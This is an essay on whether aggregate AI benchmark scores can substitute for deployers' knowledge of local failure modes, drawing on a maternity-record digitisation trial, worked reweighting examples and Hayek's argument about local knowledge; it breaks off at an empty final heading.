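# Can benchmark scores replace what AI deployers know about local failures?

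## What a benchmark score averages and what a deployer knows

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An item can be an exam question, a software bug to repair or a photograph of a page to transcribe. Most readers see a benchmark's results as an aggregate score, a single number that averages or otherwise combines results over many items or, in the indices that rank new models, over many benchmarks. Developers, the organisations that train and release models, publish such scores. Deployers, the organisations or people that use a model for a particular purpose, can consult these scores when choosing one. The EU's AI Act makes almost the same distinction. In its definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur tabulates, a "provider" develops an AI system or commissions one and brings it to market under its own name, while a "deployer"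 uses a system under its own authority for anything but personal, non-professional purposes.

People who run a system also learn things about it that no published score contains, chiefly when and how it fails on their own work. Whether a score could replace that knowledge resembles an older question in economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that statistics cannot convey knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place.

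Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, tested AI models on turning paper maternity records into database entries for a South African registry that follows about 15,000 pregnancies at 17 antenatal clinics. Staff there now type the records in by hand. Each clinic is a site, meaning one place of use with its own inputs, users, software and procedures. The form has room for three repeat HIV tests, but a patient may have eight, so careful nurses squeeze the rest into the margins. Some write dates vertically. "NAD" stands for "no abnormalities detected". In several boxes of the medical history, staff write 1 for a user, 2 for a former user and 3 for a non-user, a code the form doesn't define.

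A model that copies the "1" perfectly but misses its significance shows a failure mode, which is a recognisable way of going wrong under conditions that anyone at the clinic could describe. Local failure knowledge is what the staff know about when and how such failures happen. Comparing this knowledge with a score requires the concept of a slice, a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as handwritten forms, date fields or boxes left blank.

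### The slice formula

Many aggregate scores are plain averages. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the usual calculation out: measure the error on each test item, add up the errors, divide by the number of items. Every item counts the same, so a slice counts for as much as the number of items that the benchmark's makers happened to collect for it. If one groups the items by slice, the same average becomes

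**error rate = sum over slices of (share of inputs × error rate on that slice)**

The error rate on a slice depends on the model, but the slice's share of the inputs depends on the benchmark's makers or, in a clinic, on the patients, forms and staff. A site with different shares can therefore have a different overall error rate, even if the model performs on each kind of form as it did in the test.

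An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A benchmark has 1,000 forms, 980 ordinary and 20 handwritten, but at one clinic 30% of the forms are handwritten.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on ordinary forms | 3% | 4% |
| Error rate on handwritten forms | 60% | 10% |
| Benchmark (98% ordinary, 2% handwritten) | 4.14% | 4.12% |
| Clinic (70% ordinary, 30% handwritten) | 20.1% | 5.8% |

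The models tie on the benchmark at about 4.1%. At the clinic, where 30% of forms are handwritten, A errs on 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 60% = 20.1% of forms and B on 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%. Only the mix of forms differs between the benchmark and the clinic. The models happen to tie on the benchmark because 2% of its forms are handwritten, which is just above the one in 51 at which their error rates are equal. An office that receives only ordinary forms would do better with A, which errs on 3% of them compared with 4% for B.

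Results on real handwriting resemble those in the invented example. In *WildHandBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday handwriting, models that score above 90% on a test of printed documents reach 71.85% at best. The ranking also changes, with general-purpose models taking the top six places on handwriting even though specialised text-recognition models routinely beat them on print.

Blank boxes had a similar effect in the South African trial. GPT-5.4 had the highest median accuracy on date and number fields, 89%, when Pather and colleagues counted empty boxes that the model correctly left empty. On filled boxes alone, its median was 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74% with the blanks and 77% without them, which put it first on filled boxes, though its scores cover only 46 of the 49 forms because three images were too large for it. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the same arithmetic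 applies to them. Medical forms are mostly blank, so an average over all boxes largely measures how well a model leaves blank boxes empty.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far a different mix of items can move a comparison between two models when the items are ordered from easy to hard. The gap between the models on a benchmark differs from their gap on the inputs one cares about by at most the product of two quantities. The first is how steeply the models' difference changes along the difficulty scale. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the two mixes, which measures how much weight one would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one mix into the other. If the gap on the inputs one cares about is larger than that product, the benchmark must rank the two models in the same order.

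The invented forms fit the theorem. With ordinary forms at one end of the scale and handwritten forms at the other, the comparison swings by 51 points, from A ahead by 1 to B ahead by 50. The clinic has moved 28% of the weight from ordinary to handwritten forms, and B's lead grows by exactly 51 × 0.28 = 14.28 points.

### Other proportions and missing conditions

Benchmark makers don't have to match any particular deployer's mix of tasks, and mostly they don't. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto the 1,016 occupations of the US labour market. They found that the tasks lean heavily towards programming, while most people work, and most of the money is, in other fields. When a benchmark has the right slices in the wrong amounts, which we can call a proportion gap, a deployer can correct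 it by reweighting, which means multiplying each slice's error rate on the benchmark by its share at the site and adding the results. The clinic's figures in the table were calculated this way.

The repair requires the clinic to know its own mix and someone to publish results by slice, since the aggregate score alone does not contain them. Small slices also give imprecise error rates. Two errors in 20 handwritten forms are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, and twelve in 20 with a rate from 36% to 81% (95% confidence intervals). Carrying those ranges through puts B's error rate at the clinic between 3% and 12% and A's between 13% and 26%. These ranges are enough to choose B, but too wide to decide how many people the clinic needs to correct mistakes.

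The slices must also be the right ones, and choosing them takes some knowledge. Even "handwritten" is a coarse label. In *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), another handwriting benchmark, one specialised model leads its class on most measures of English text, and a different one leads on some measures of Chinese. In medical imaging, differences of this sort within a good average are called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. According to *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), finding the subsets at risk takes extensive knowledge of the use case and of the images likely to come in. So even the gap that arithmetic can close may require someone who knows the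 site to define the slices.

A benchmark's makers can partly balance it themselves. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) removed items that were too similar to one another, most aggressively from the lopsided benchmarks, and accuracy on individual subject areas often moved closer to the overall mean. This helps a reader who wants to know about broad competence, but does little for a clinic whose own mix of cases is lopsided.

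Reweighting can't correct for a coverage gap, where the benchmark has no items of the relevant kind. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's forms are faint carbon copies, which the benchmark lacks, and the rest keep their old mix. Model B's error rate is then 0.9 × 5.8% plus 0.1 times an unknown number, so it could be anywhere from 5.2% to 15.2%, and no calculation from the benchmark's results can narrow the range. Sun and colleagues also find gaps along the difficulty scale. Eight of the 25 benchmarks they examined had no items in a stretch at least a tenth of the scale long. They prove that if a model improves only within a stretch no wider than the largest gap, then in the worst case no number of repeated tests on the benchmark can detect the improvement.

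A coverage gap can occur even when the input looks familiar. The clinic's "1" looks like any other "1", but the benchmark lacks the local rule about what it means. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method that separates this case from the others. In its example, a model trained on West Virginia data predicts whether people have jobs with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. Part of such a drop can arise because Maryland has more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, and reweighting the old data can help with that part. Part can arise because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states. The rest comes from kinds of people who barely appear in the West Virginia data. Fixing these last two parts may require collecting new data in Maryland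 or recording something about people that the old data left out.

The registry's staff knew most of what the model was missing. Pather and colleagues added 16 rules to the model's instructions, covering date formats, abbreviations, check-box habits and clinical shorthand, and gave it lists of the permitted answers. For boxes with a fixed choice of answers, these changes raised scores by over 60% on measures that weight every possible answer equally, however rare, but by only 2–5% on measures that weight answers by how often they occur. Someone who saw only the second set of scores would conclude that local rules hardly matter.

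### Ranking models, predicting a rate, anticipating failures

People ask a score to do three jobs, and it can succeed at one while failing at another.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of a benchmark score, because only the order has to carry over. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the record of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures. When other researchers built a new test set following the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse than before, but their order held, as it did on several very different sets of pictures. The original scores would therefore have helped a buyer choose the better model, but not predict how often it would be wrong. Rankings can still be noise when scores are close. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the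 wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second.

Predicting the failure rate at a site requires getting the level right as well as the order. Even the average failure rate across a wider population of similar questions won't predict the site's rate unless its inputs resemble that population. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) shows how an average can mislead by imagining a bridge of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans are the dangerous ones. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A walker spends four fifths of the crossing on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Both calculations are correct, but the engineer's counts each span equally, while the walker's weights spans by length and so reflects how much of the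 crossing is dangerous.

The remaining job is to anticipate which failures a site will see, and an aggregate score is almost no help with this. A and B both have an error rate of 4.1%, though one of them fails on most handwriting. That rate also counts a misread HIV result and a misspelt street name as one error each. To find failure modes, someone has to examine individual failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators in the network's member countries and the European Union to read the records of individual runs, because misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals may not be visible in aggregate metrics.

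This kind of knowledge can change which model is the better choice. In Gans's model, a user who knows only a tool's average quality may be right to refuse it, while a user who knows where it is reliable gains by using it only there. Once the clinic's staff know that A cannot read handwriting, they can give the handwritten forms to a clerk and let A do the others, where it errs on 3% against B's 4%. A then makes errors on 2.1% of all the clinic's forms, and the clerk may add some, whereas B working alone errs on 5.8%. A, which had looked like the worse model for this clinic, is then the better one to buy, provided that the clerk is accurate and costs less than the errors would.

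## Hayek's argument that statistics cannot carry local knowledge

The clinic could choose between models A and B only because someone there knew what its forms looked like. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a short essay about planning whole economies, Hayek considers whether a central authority can do without such knowledge. The essay came late in a dispute that had started 25 years earlier.

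After the First World War, Otto Neurath argued in Vienna that the war had shown central planning of a complex economy to be feasible, and he thought money would even become unnecessary (Lynne Kiesling, *AI and Economic Calculation*, Knowledge Problem). Ludwig von Mises disagreed in 1920. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) reduces his argument to three steps. If the state owns all the land, machines and materials, there is no market in them. Without a market, they have no prices that reflect how scarce each is. Without such prices, a planner who could build a bridge from either steel or concrete can't tell which would be more wasteful.

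Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error. As Robert Heilbroner put it in a 1990 article that Boettke and colleagues quote, the board only had to watch its warehouses, lowering a price if stocks rose and raising it if they ran down too fast. Heilbroner recalled a general feeling at the time that Lange had won, but by 1990 Heilbroner himself had concluded that Mises was right.

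Hayek agrees with mathematical economists that if one mind had all the information about what people want and what means are available, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of logic. But separate people each hold only pieces of that information, and the pieces often contradict each other. He also says that everyone plans, so the dispute is about who should do the planning. The answer depends on whether it is easier to bring all the relevant knowledge to one authority or to give individuals the little extra they need to fit their plans to everyone else's.

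### What experts can know

The result of this comparison depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek concedes that scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules, may be safest with a body of well-chosen experts, though someone still has to choose them. An example would be the melting point of tin, which is the same everywhere. He contrasts this with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent who knows about little except temporary opportunities, and someone who knows of an idle machine. An expert could not work out any of this from general rules, and Hayek thinks such knowledge is quite as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

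Knowledge of how an AI system fails could be general or local. If a model misreads dates written vertically, anyone with the model and a few such forms can discover it, and professional testers may well do so before any clinic does. But a tester elsewhere has no reason to suspect that the nurses at one clinic write 1 for a current user. Hayek's case against statistics applies if most failure knowledge is like the nurses' code, but he concedes that central experts can hold the general kind, which may turn out to be most of it. Many failures involve both kinds, as when a model that tends to take undefined codes at face value reads a clinic's own code.

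Hayek returned to the distinction in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (English translation, 2002). He argued that scientific discoveries have ample time to prove their worth because science looks for permanent features of the world, whereas the usefulness of knowing particular circumstances is largely temporary. A model's failures fall between the two, since they can be the same at every site and still disappear when the developer releases a new version.

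### Four claims about statistics

The essay runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Statistics lump together items whose differences matter to the decision.
2. Circumstances change faster than reports about them travel.
3. Some knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".
4. Decisions must therefore be left to the "man on the spot".

Statisticians lump different things together because they have to decide which things count as the same before adding them up. A national total of coal might include one heap beside a furnace and another at the far end of a flooded railway line, but the furnace's manager can use only the first. Finer categories help, as slices did for the clinic, but they require more reports.

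The claim about speed rests on Hayek's view that economic problems arise only from change. If a plan could stay in force for years, drawing it up centrally would be much easier. He thought businesses could not rely on such lasting plans, and that just keeping costs from rising took much of a manager's energy. The strength of the claim depends on reporting technology, which has improved a great deal since 1945.

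Hayek suspected that economists overlooked small-scale change because they looked at aggregates, which are much steadier than the details. Statisticians sometimes attributed this steadiness to the law of large numbers, the tendency of large numbers of independent random ups and downs to cancel out. Hayek answered that there were too few elements for that. Suppose a factory has ten suppliers and each fails to deliver on one day in ten, independently of the others. At least two will fail on about 26% of days, so chance alone would not keep deliveries steady. With 10,000 suppliers, it would keep the daily total within 1% of 9,000 on nearly every day, but no factory has that many. The factory's deliveries are steady because, in Hayek's phrase, B steps in "at once when A fails to deliver". A planner who saw only the total would see ten deliveries every day and might conclude that the factory didn't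 need the person who calls B.

Hayek is blunter about averages in his 1968 lecture, where he says they combine many things with very different causes. Regularities in them often hold but sometimes fail, and a theory built from the aggregates cannot specify the conditions under which they will hold. He still accepted such figures, where nothing better is available, as rules of thumb that may give predictions one couldn't get any other way.

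The third claim is the most quoted, and it is less clear than it looks. Hayek supports it in the next sentence by describing how statistics lump things together. On that reading, the problem is with statistics, not language. The shipper can say that Thursday's boat has room for 40 tonnes, and the information is lost only when someone adds it to a national figure for shipping capacity.

Later writers usually give the claim a stronger meaning by treating local knowledge as tacit, which means that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek for the view that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", in a *Wall Street Journal* passage reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx, 2026). The word "tacit" doesn't appear in Hayek's 1945 essay. The idea owes most to Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".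 Howes (2020), in *F.A. Hayek on the Discovery Use and Transmission of Knowledge*, gives the example of technicians who see objects in an X-ray that looks like random shapes to anyone else, probably without consciously considering the clues they rely on. Hayek came close to this idea in 1968, when he wrote that a person could not recite most of his skills in detail or report them to a government agency, because they consist largely of an ability to notice certain conditions.

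So there are two separate obstacles to passing on local knowledge. Some of it can be written down but not expressed as a statistic, and some of what a trained eye notices can't be written down at all. The rules that Pather and colleagues wrote for the South African registry overcame the first obstacle, because what the staff knew could be put into sentences.

The conclusion about the man on the spot follows from the other three claims only if his knowledge can't inform the decision in any other way. Hayek allows one other way, writing that unique information is of use only if the decisions that depend on it are left to the person who has it "or are made with his active coöperation". Leaving decisions to that person also solves only half of Hayek's problem, because someone who knows his own surroundings intimately may know nothing about the rest of the economy.

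### The price of tin

Hayek uses the example of tin to explain how prices supply the other half. When a source of tin disappears or a new use for tin turns up, people who use tin need to know only that they should now use less of it. They don't need to know which of the two things happened, and Hayek finds this very significant.

This example uses invented figures to show what the price does. Four firms use 100 tonnes of tin at $20 a kilogram, and each has a price above which it would rather do without tin.

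| | Tin used (tonnes) | Highest price it would pay (per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | 40 | $60 |
| Bronze foundry | 20 | $35 |
| Cannery | 30 | $24 |
| Toy maker | 10 | $22 |

A mine closes and only 60 tonnes remain. The firms bid against one another, and the price climbs. Above $22 a kilogram the toy maker drops out, and above $24 the cannery switches to aluminium. This frees the missing 40 tonnes, 10 from the toy maker and 30 from the cannery, and the price settles between $24 and $35. The uses the two firms gave up were worth $940,000 (10,000 kg at $22 plus 30,000 kg at $24).

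A planning board that knew only how much tin each firm used might cut every firm's supply by 40%. The solder maker would lose 16 tonnes, the foundry 8, the cannery 12 and the toy maker 4, and the lost uses would be worth about $1.6 million. To match the result reached through the price, the board would need the figures in the last column of the table. The cannery's $24 may depend on what an aluminium dealer offered it that week, which its manager never had to tell anybody. If the 40 tonnes had instead gone to a new buyer who outbid the cannery, the four firms would have done exactly the same things. The effects also reach people who have never bought tin, because the cannery's order makes aluminium a little scarcer for them.

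Hayek therefore can't be objecting to numbers, even ones that leave nearly everything out. A price is a single number and omits more than most statistics do, yet he compares it to a dial that an engineer watches and praises how little anyone needs to know to respond correctly. A price differs from a statistic in where it comes from. A statistician collects reports, sorts them and adds them up, whereas a price moves because the cannery's manager stops buying. What he knows affects the price even if he couldn't explain it, but a benchmark score stays the same whatever its readers learn.

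Prices do this only under certain conditions. Hayek says they work less well as they become more rigid. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs his argument step by step, counts competition and property rights among its premises. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied why firms exist, accepted much of Hayek's analysis but denied that prices usually contain all the information a decision needs. According to *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024), this is how Williamson explained why firms put some transactions under a manager instead of buying on the market. The tin example also concerns a decision for which the cause is irrelevant, whereas anyone who has to reopen the mine will need to know why it closed.

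### Lange's computer

Lange returned to the dispute in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). As he remembered it, his opponents had said that a planner would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations, which was impossible in practice. If he were rewriting his old essay, he said, he would answer "so what's the trouble?", because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He saw the market as a computing device that predates electronics and finds a solution by raising and lowering prices until supply equals demand. In his view it was slow and went through booms and slumps along the way, and every price change made some people richer and others poorer.

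Lange still gave the market a large role. He thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that computed forecasts for consumer goods would have to be confirmed by what people actually bought. He preferred the computer for long-term investment because current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes.

The computer's speed answers an objection about arithmetic, but Hayek's objection in 1945 was that nobody has the numbers to put into the equations. In the tin example, a computer could instantly work out the best allocation from the last column of the table, but Lange doesn't explain how it would get that column. His 1930s proposal handled this problem better. A board that raised the price whenever its stocks of tin ran low would also have reached $24 and seen the cannery stop buying, without asking it why. The board would use what people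 know by watching how they react. Hayek could still object that the board would be slow and would set one price for goods that differ in quality and location.

Simulations have the same difficulty. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning methods in a simulation where the planner sees a noisy signal of demand, corrected with local information, rather than true demand. This is more realistic than Lange's equations, but the paper acknowledges that its experiment does not yet give the competing systems a common discovery problem.

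### AI that writes down what people know

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) address the part of the argument that Lange passed over. They accept that central control used to fail because local knowledge couldn't be transferred, but argue that powerful AI will make much of it transferable.

The model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Each café has a physical asset, the shop and its ovens, and an information asset, which is what the manager knows about the neighbourhood. The shop is worth nothing without the knowledge. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning local tastes, so a manager's incentive to do so depends partly on what they would have left if negotiations with headquarters broke down. They would have nothing unless they owned the shop, in which case they could carry on alone. As long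 as managers can't transfer their knowledge, the chain therefore produces more if they own their shops, which is a formal version of Hayek's conclusion.

If AI can record the knowledge and copy it, headquarters can own both the shop and the knowledge. It can then coordinate the cafés, provided it can keep track of them. Central ownership is sure to produce more when

**λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))**

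Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only five, the condition holds when coordination makes extra effort about 2.5 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, 1.24 times is enough. Central ownership may still be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

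Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make knowledge movable by digitising records and by learning skills from the traces skilled people leave, such as transcripts and eye movements. AI also finds patterns that no person could. Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. One of the founders said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%.

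These cases show that a company can run a good deal of local business from the centre, and they especially weaken Hayek's claim about speed. But a cookie shop sells a few products made to fixed recipes, which makes it one of the easier businesses to plan, and retail can become concentrated for many reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also name an important exception, the "long tail" of rare situations with little or no data, where radiologists, for example, still have an advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this exception to shrink.

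They end their quotation of Hayek's sentence about unique information at "left to him" and omit his alternative, that decisions be made with the person's active cooperation. This makes the choice look starker than it was for Hayek. A headquarters that asks its managers what has changed this week and acts on the answers still needs people on the spot, even if it makes every decision itself.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a discussion of their chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way the knowledge will move. In a franchise, he writes, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers the local work. AI could give a single restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain and make headquarters less necessary. He also has doubts about using a model of firms to draw conclusions about Hayek and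 socialism.

### Knowledge that arises in exchange

Hayek's defenders also argue that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people trade. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or at least unused. Davidson illustrates this with an example from Kiesling. If someone asked you out of the blue what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, you probably couldn't say. You find out at the airport, where the can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day, when a café offers it for $1.49. No system could have collected your answer earlier, because you didn't have one. Boettke and Candela (2023) likewise conclude in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that better computing cannot replace discovery through competition.

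Hayek's argument has been used to support regulation as well as free markets. Daron Acemoglu, in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, also reads Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as its use, but concludes that governments should regulate AI companies because they centralise information too.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. To train a model on recordings of such meetings, someone would first have to decide what to record, and might keep the transcript and the outcome but leave out the handshake. Making that choice already requires some of the judgment that the model was supposed to learn. The essay also gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its market research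 had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and which people came to want partly because it existed.

The argument is persuasive about wants, but less so about facts that exist before anyone looks for them. One of the Cosmos Institute's own examples of local knowledge is a farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains badly, but a surveyor or a sensor could find that out too. The institute also admits that computers can now drive, a skill Polanyi thought no theory could teach. Even for wants, Davidson grants that a machine can use weather data and past sales to forecast how much sparkling water a café will sell, though people must already have been buying drinks. Hayek also conceded that nobody can check how much competition discovers in the cases that matter, because an observer who already knew all the facts would not need competition to find them.

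Some failures of AI systems exist before deployment, while others arise only once people use the system. A model that misreads vertical dates does so whether or not a clinic has bought it, so a tester can find the fault in advance. But nurses may start to write differently once they know that a machine will read their forms, and a tester cannot find the resulting failures before that change happens.

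## The case that scores cannot replace what deployers know

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they usually test a model alone, which leaves out what people do with its output and how the output changes their behaviour. Nurses who write differently because a machine will read their words are a small example. In the paper's terms, how often a model summarises a document correctly is a question about first-order effects, while whether staff who rely on those summaries do better work is a question about second-order effects. A higher score for correct summaries doesn't show that the staff do better work. They also argue that some failures appear only in a particular setting or after long use.

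*Reality Check*, a position paper, proposes that evaluators first ask the people affected what problem the system should solve and what would count as success. Hundreds or thousands of people would then use the system in field tests over days or weeks, while evaluators record what those people do with its output. Red teams, which deliberately try to make a system fail, would look for further problems. The paper reports no results from such tests, and it acknowledges that many people see this kind of work as slow and expensive compared with running a benchmark.

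Two of the same researchers have since set up an organisation to do it, a forum at Virginia State University called FRAME, which Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. FRAME intends to measure "user entropy", their term for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit AI into their work. Benchmark makers treat this variety as noise. Managers must currently decide whether to deploy a system without good evidence of how it behaves in organisations like theirs, which Schwartz and Waters call the decision-maker's dilemma. A manager who reads that a model has an "11% hallucination rate", meaning that it makes things up that often, still has to ask 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions.

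FRAME plans to run each test scenario twice, once with a panel of people and once with a scripted chatbot session. Comparing the two would show what real users add. The panel logs record whether people used the AI or ignored it, how many steps they took, and whether they overrode its advice or went back to their old way of working. FRAME would then publish indicators such as rework, early signs of harm and value to the organisation, though Schwartz and Waters leave the exact formulas for later. The forum sells sponsorships and licences to its results, so it gains if deployers find benchmarks insufficient. Its rules bar sponsors from deciding methods or publication.

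This remedy is fairly centralised. FRAME would spare each organisation the cost of its own tests, and it would recreate workplaces using panels of, for example, qualified nurses, without using any employer's internal data. Such a panel could show how nurses in general respond to a machine that reads their notes, but it would not reveal one clinic's private codes unless someone from the clinic mentioned them. Schwartz and Waters therefore make a weaker claim than Hayek's. They think today's scores omit use in context, but that a central body could measure a good deal of it.

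### Arguments that start from Hayek

The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reaches a similar view. It cites a comparison of existing clinical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs. The relevant part of the review does not argue from Hayek, and neither do the two papers above.

Jan Gogoll's *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* starts from Hayek to explain why software companies with sincere ethical principles still build harmful products. In one example, a programmer knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for it to be deleted, but sees this as a trade-off between storage and speed. A manager may know what the company promised its customers about privacy, but not how the storage works. No single person has all the knowledge needed to spot the problem, although the company as a whole does.

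Gogoll thinks that most of Hayek's premises hold inside organisations, where knowledge is also scattered, local and quickly out of date, but that organisations lack a price system. Budgets and performance targets can partly replace prices when the problem is waste, but a decision that violates someone's privacy doesn't raise any price. Reporting rules don't solve this either, because programmers told to report anything with ethical implications must first be able to recognise them. Those who can may find that colleagues trust programmers about code but discount what they say about ethics.

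His argument also complicates the case for deployers. In another of his examples, a function silently drops badly formed records. Suppose the clinic's software dropped the records of patients with more than three HIV tests because the extra results were in the margin. The programmers would know about the function and the nurses about the margins. Neither the clinic's local knowledge alone nor a benchmark score would reveal the failure.

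Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* extends Hayek's point to evaluation. The company notes that a common measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks that models can complete on their own. It argues that what people and AI achieve together is harder to measure and that no lab can measure it alone, so every organisation has to judge for itself. Thinking Machines builds tools for customising models, so it benefits if customers agree. It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where one can state the goal in full and no relevant knowledge is hidden. Deployers should therefore have less of a knowledge advantage over testers on tasks that resemble chess.

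Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that tests are incomplete proxies, and that simulations can't supply what they miss because some of that knowledge arises only in exchange. He calls this "basically a Hayekian point" about how AI companies improve their models, though he isn't sure he understands Hayek well.

### Three of Hayek's claims, applied to AI failures

Hayek's first claim was that statistics lump together things whose differences matter. Schwartz and Waters describe safety filters that search for particular words. "Self-harm" can appear in a message from someone in crisis, but also in a news article or a public health campaign, and a filter that ignores context will treat them all alike. Suppose it flags 50 texts in a week at a crisis line and 50 at a health department's press office. At the crisis line, 45 may be cries for help, while at the press office, 45 may be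 drafts of the department's own leaflets. A score that counts flagged texts as harms prevented would be the same in both places, though a press officer would quickly notice the problem. Testers could fix this by sorting texts by purpose, but they would first need someone to tell them to do so.

The second claim was that circumstances change faster than reports travel. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Teams write instructions and checks to suit how a particular model behaves, and a newer model can break them, so some teams keep old models running beside the new ones. A developer can publish scores on the day it releases a model, but those scores don't cover how the model works with one team's instructions. A team that has its own tests can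 rerun them and find out within hours. Rapid change is therefore a good reason to test locally, but only a weak argument against testing in general.

Hayek's third claim was that some knowledge can't enter into statistics. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve said they began with "vibe checks", informal trials in which they judged the output by feel, and only three could explain at all clearly what they did. To catch dialogue that didn't suit its speaker, one designer of a creative writing assistant judged whether a line, said aloud, sounded like the character she heard in her head, and scored it out of ten in a spreadsheet.

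She probably couldn't have written down a rule for a benchmark to apply, but her marks are numbers that anyone could average. A statistic can therefore include judgments based on tacit knowledge, but not the reasons for them. Someone who saw only an average of six out of ten would know that the dialogue needed work but not what was wrong with it.

Even whether something counts as a failure can depend on who is judging. Another participant, who worked on voice interfaces for cars, described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, but the person who made the request was delighted.

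### Workarounds that hide failures

The factory in the discussion of Hayek received steady deliveries because somebody called supplier B whenever A failed. People who work with AI systems often do something similar. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026), a study of an automated ride service, found that frontline workers smoothed things over when the system's decisions were operationally valid but clashed with what passengers expected. This became routine, and nobody formally recognised it as work. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarises research at two sites in the waste industry, where workers constantly adjusted and repaired an AI system to make up the difference between what it supposedly did and what it actually did. In *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of one organisation, some of the hidden work was political. Bureaucracy once blocked progress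 for months until a senior academic intervened.

Suppose an AI system misreads 80 of every 1,000 forms that a clinic sends to a registry, and a clerk who has learned where it goes wrong corrects 72 of them. The registry receives eight bad forms, an error rate of 0.8%. A manager who sees only that figure might decide that the clinic doesn't need the clerk, but without her the rate would rise to 8%. Or the manager might buy a better model that misreads only 40 forms. If it makes mistakes where the clerk hasn't learned to look, and she catches only half of them, the registry receives 20 bad forms instead of eight.

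The clerk's corrections keep the fault out of the clinic's own statistics, but a benchmark with the right forms in it would reveal the full 8%, because nobody corrects a model's answers during a test. Workarounds are therefore as much a problem for deployers who rely on their own figures as for those who rely on published scores. User complaints don't solve this. Schwartz and Waters warn that feedback buttons and incident logs are prone to survivorship bias, since people who have given up on a tool may leave no trace in them. The benchmark still wouldn't measure the clerk's contribution, including the time she spends and her knowledge of where to look.

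### How deployers use scores

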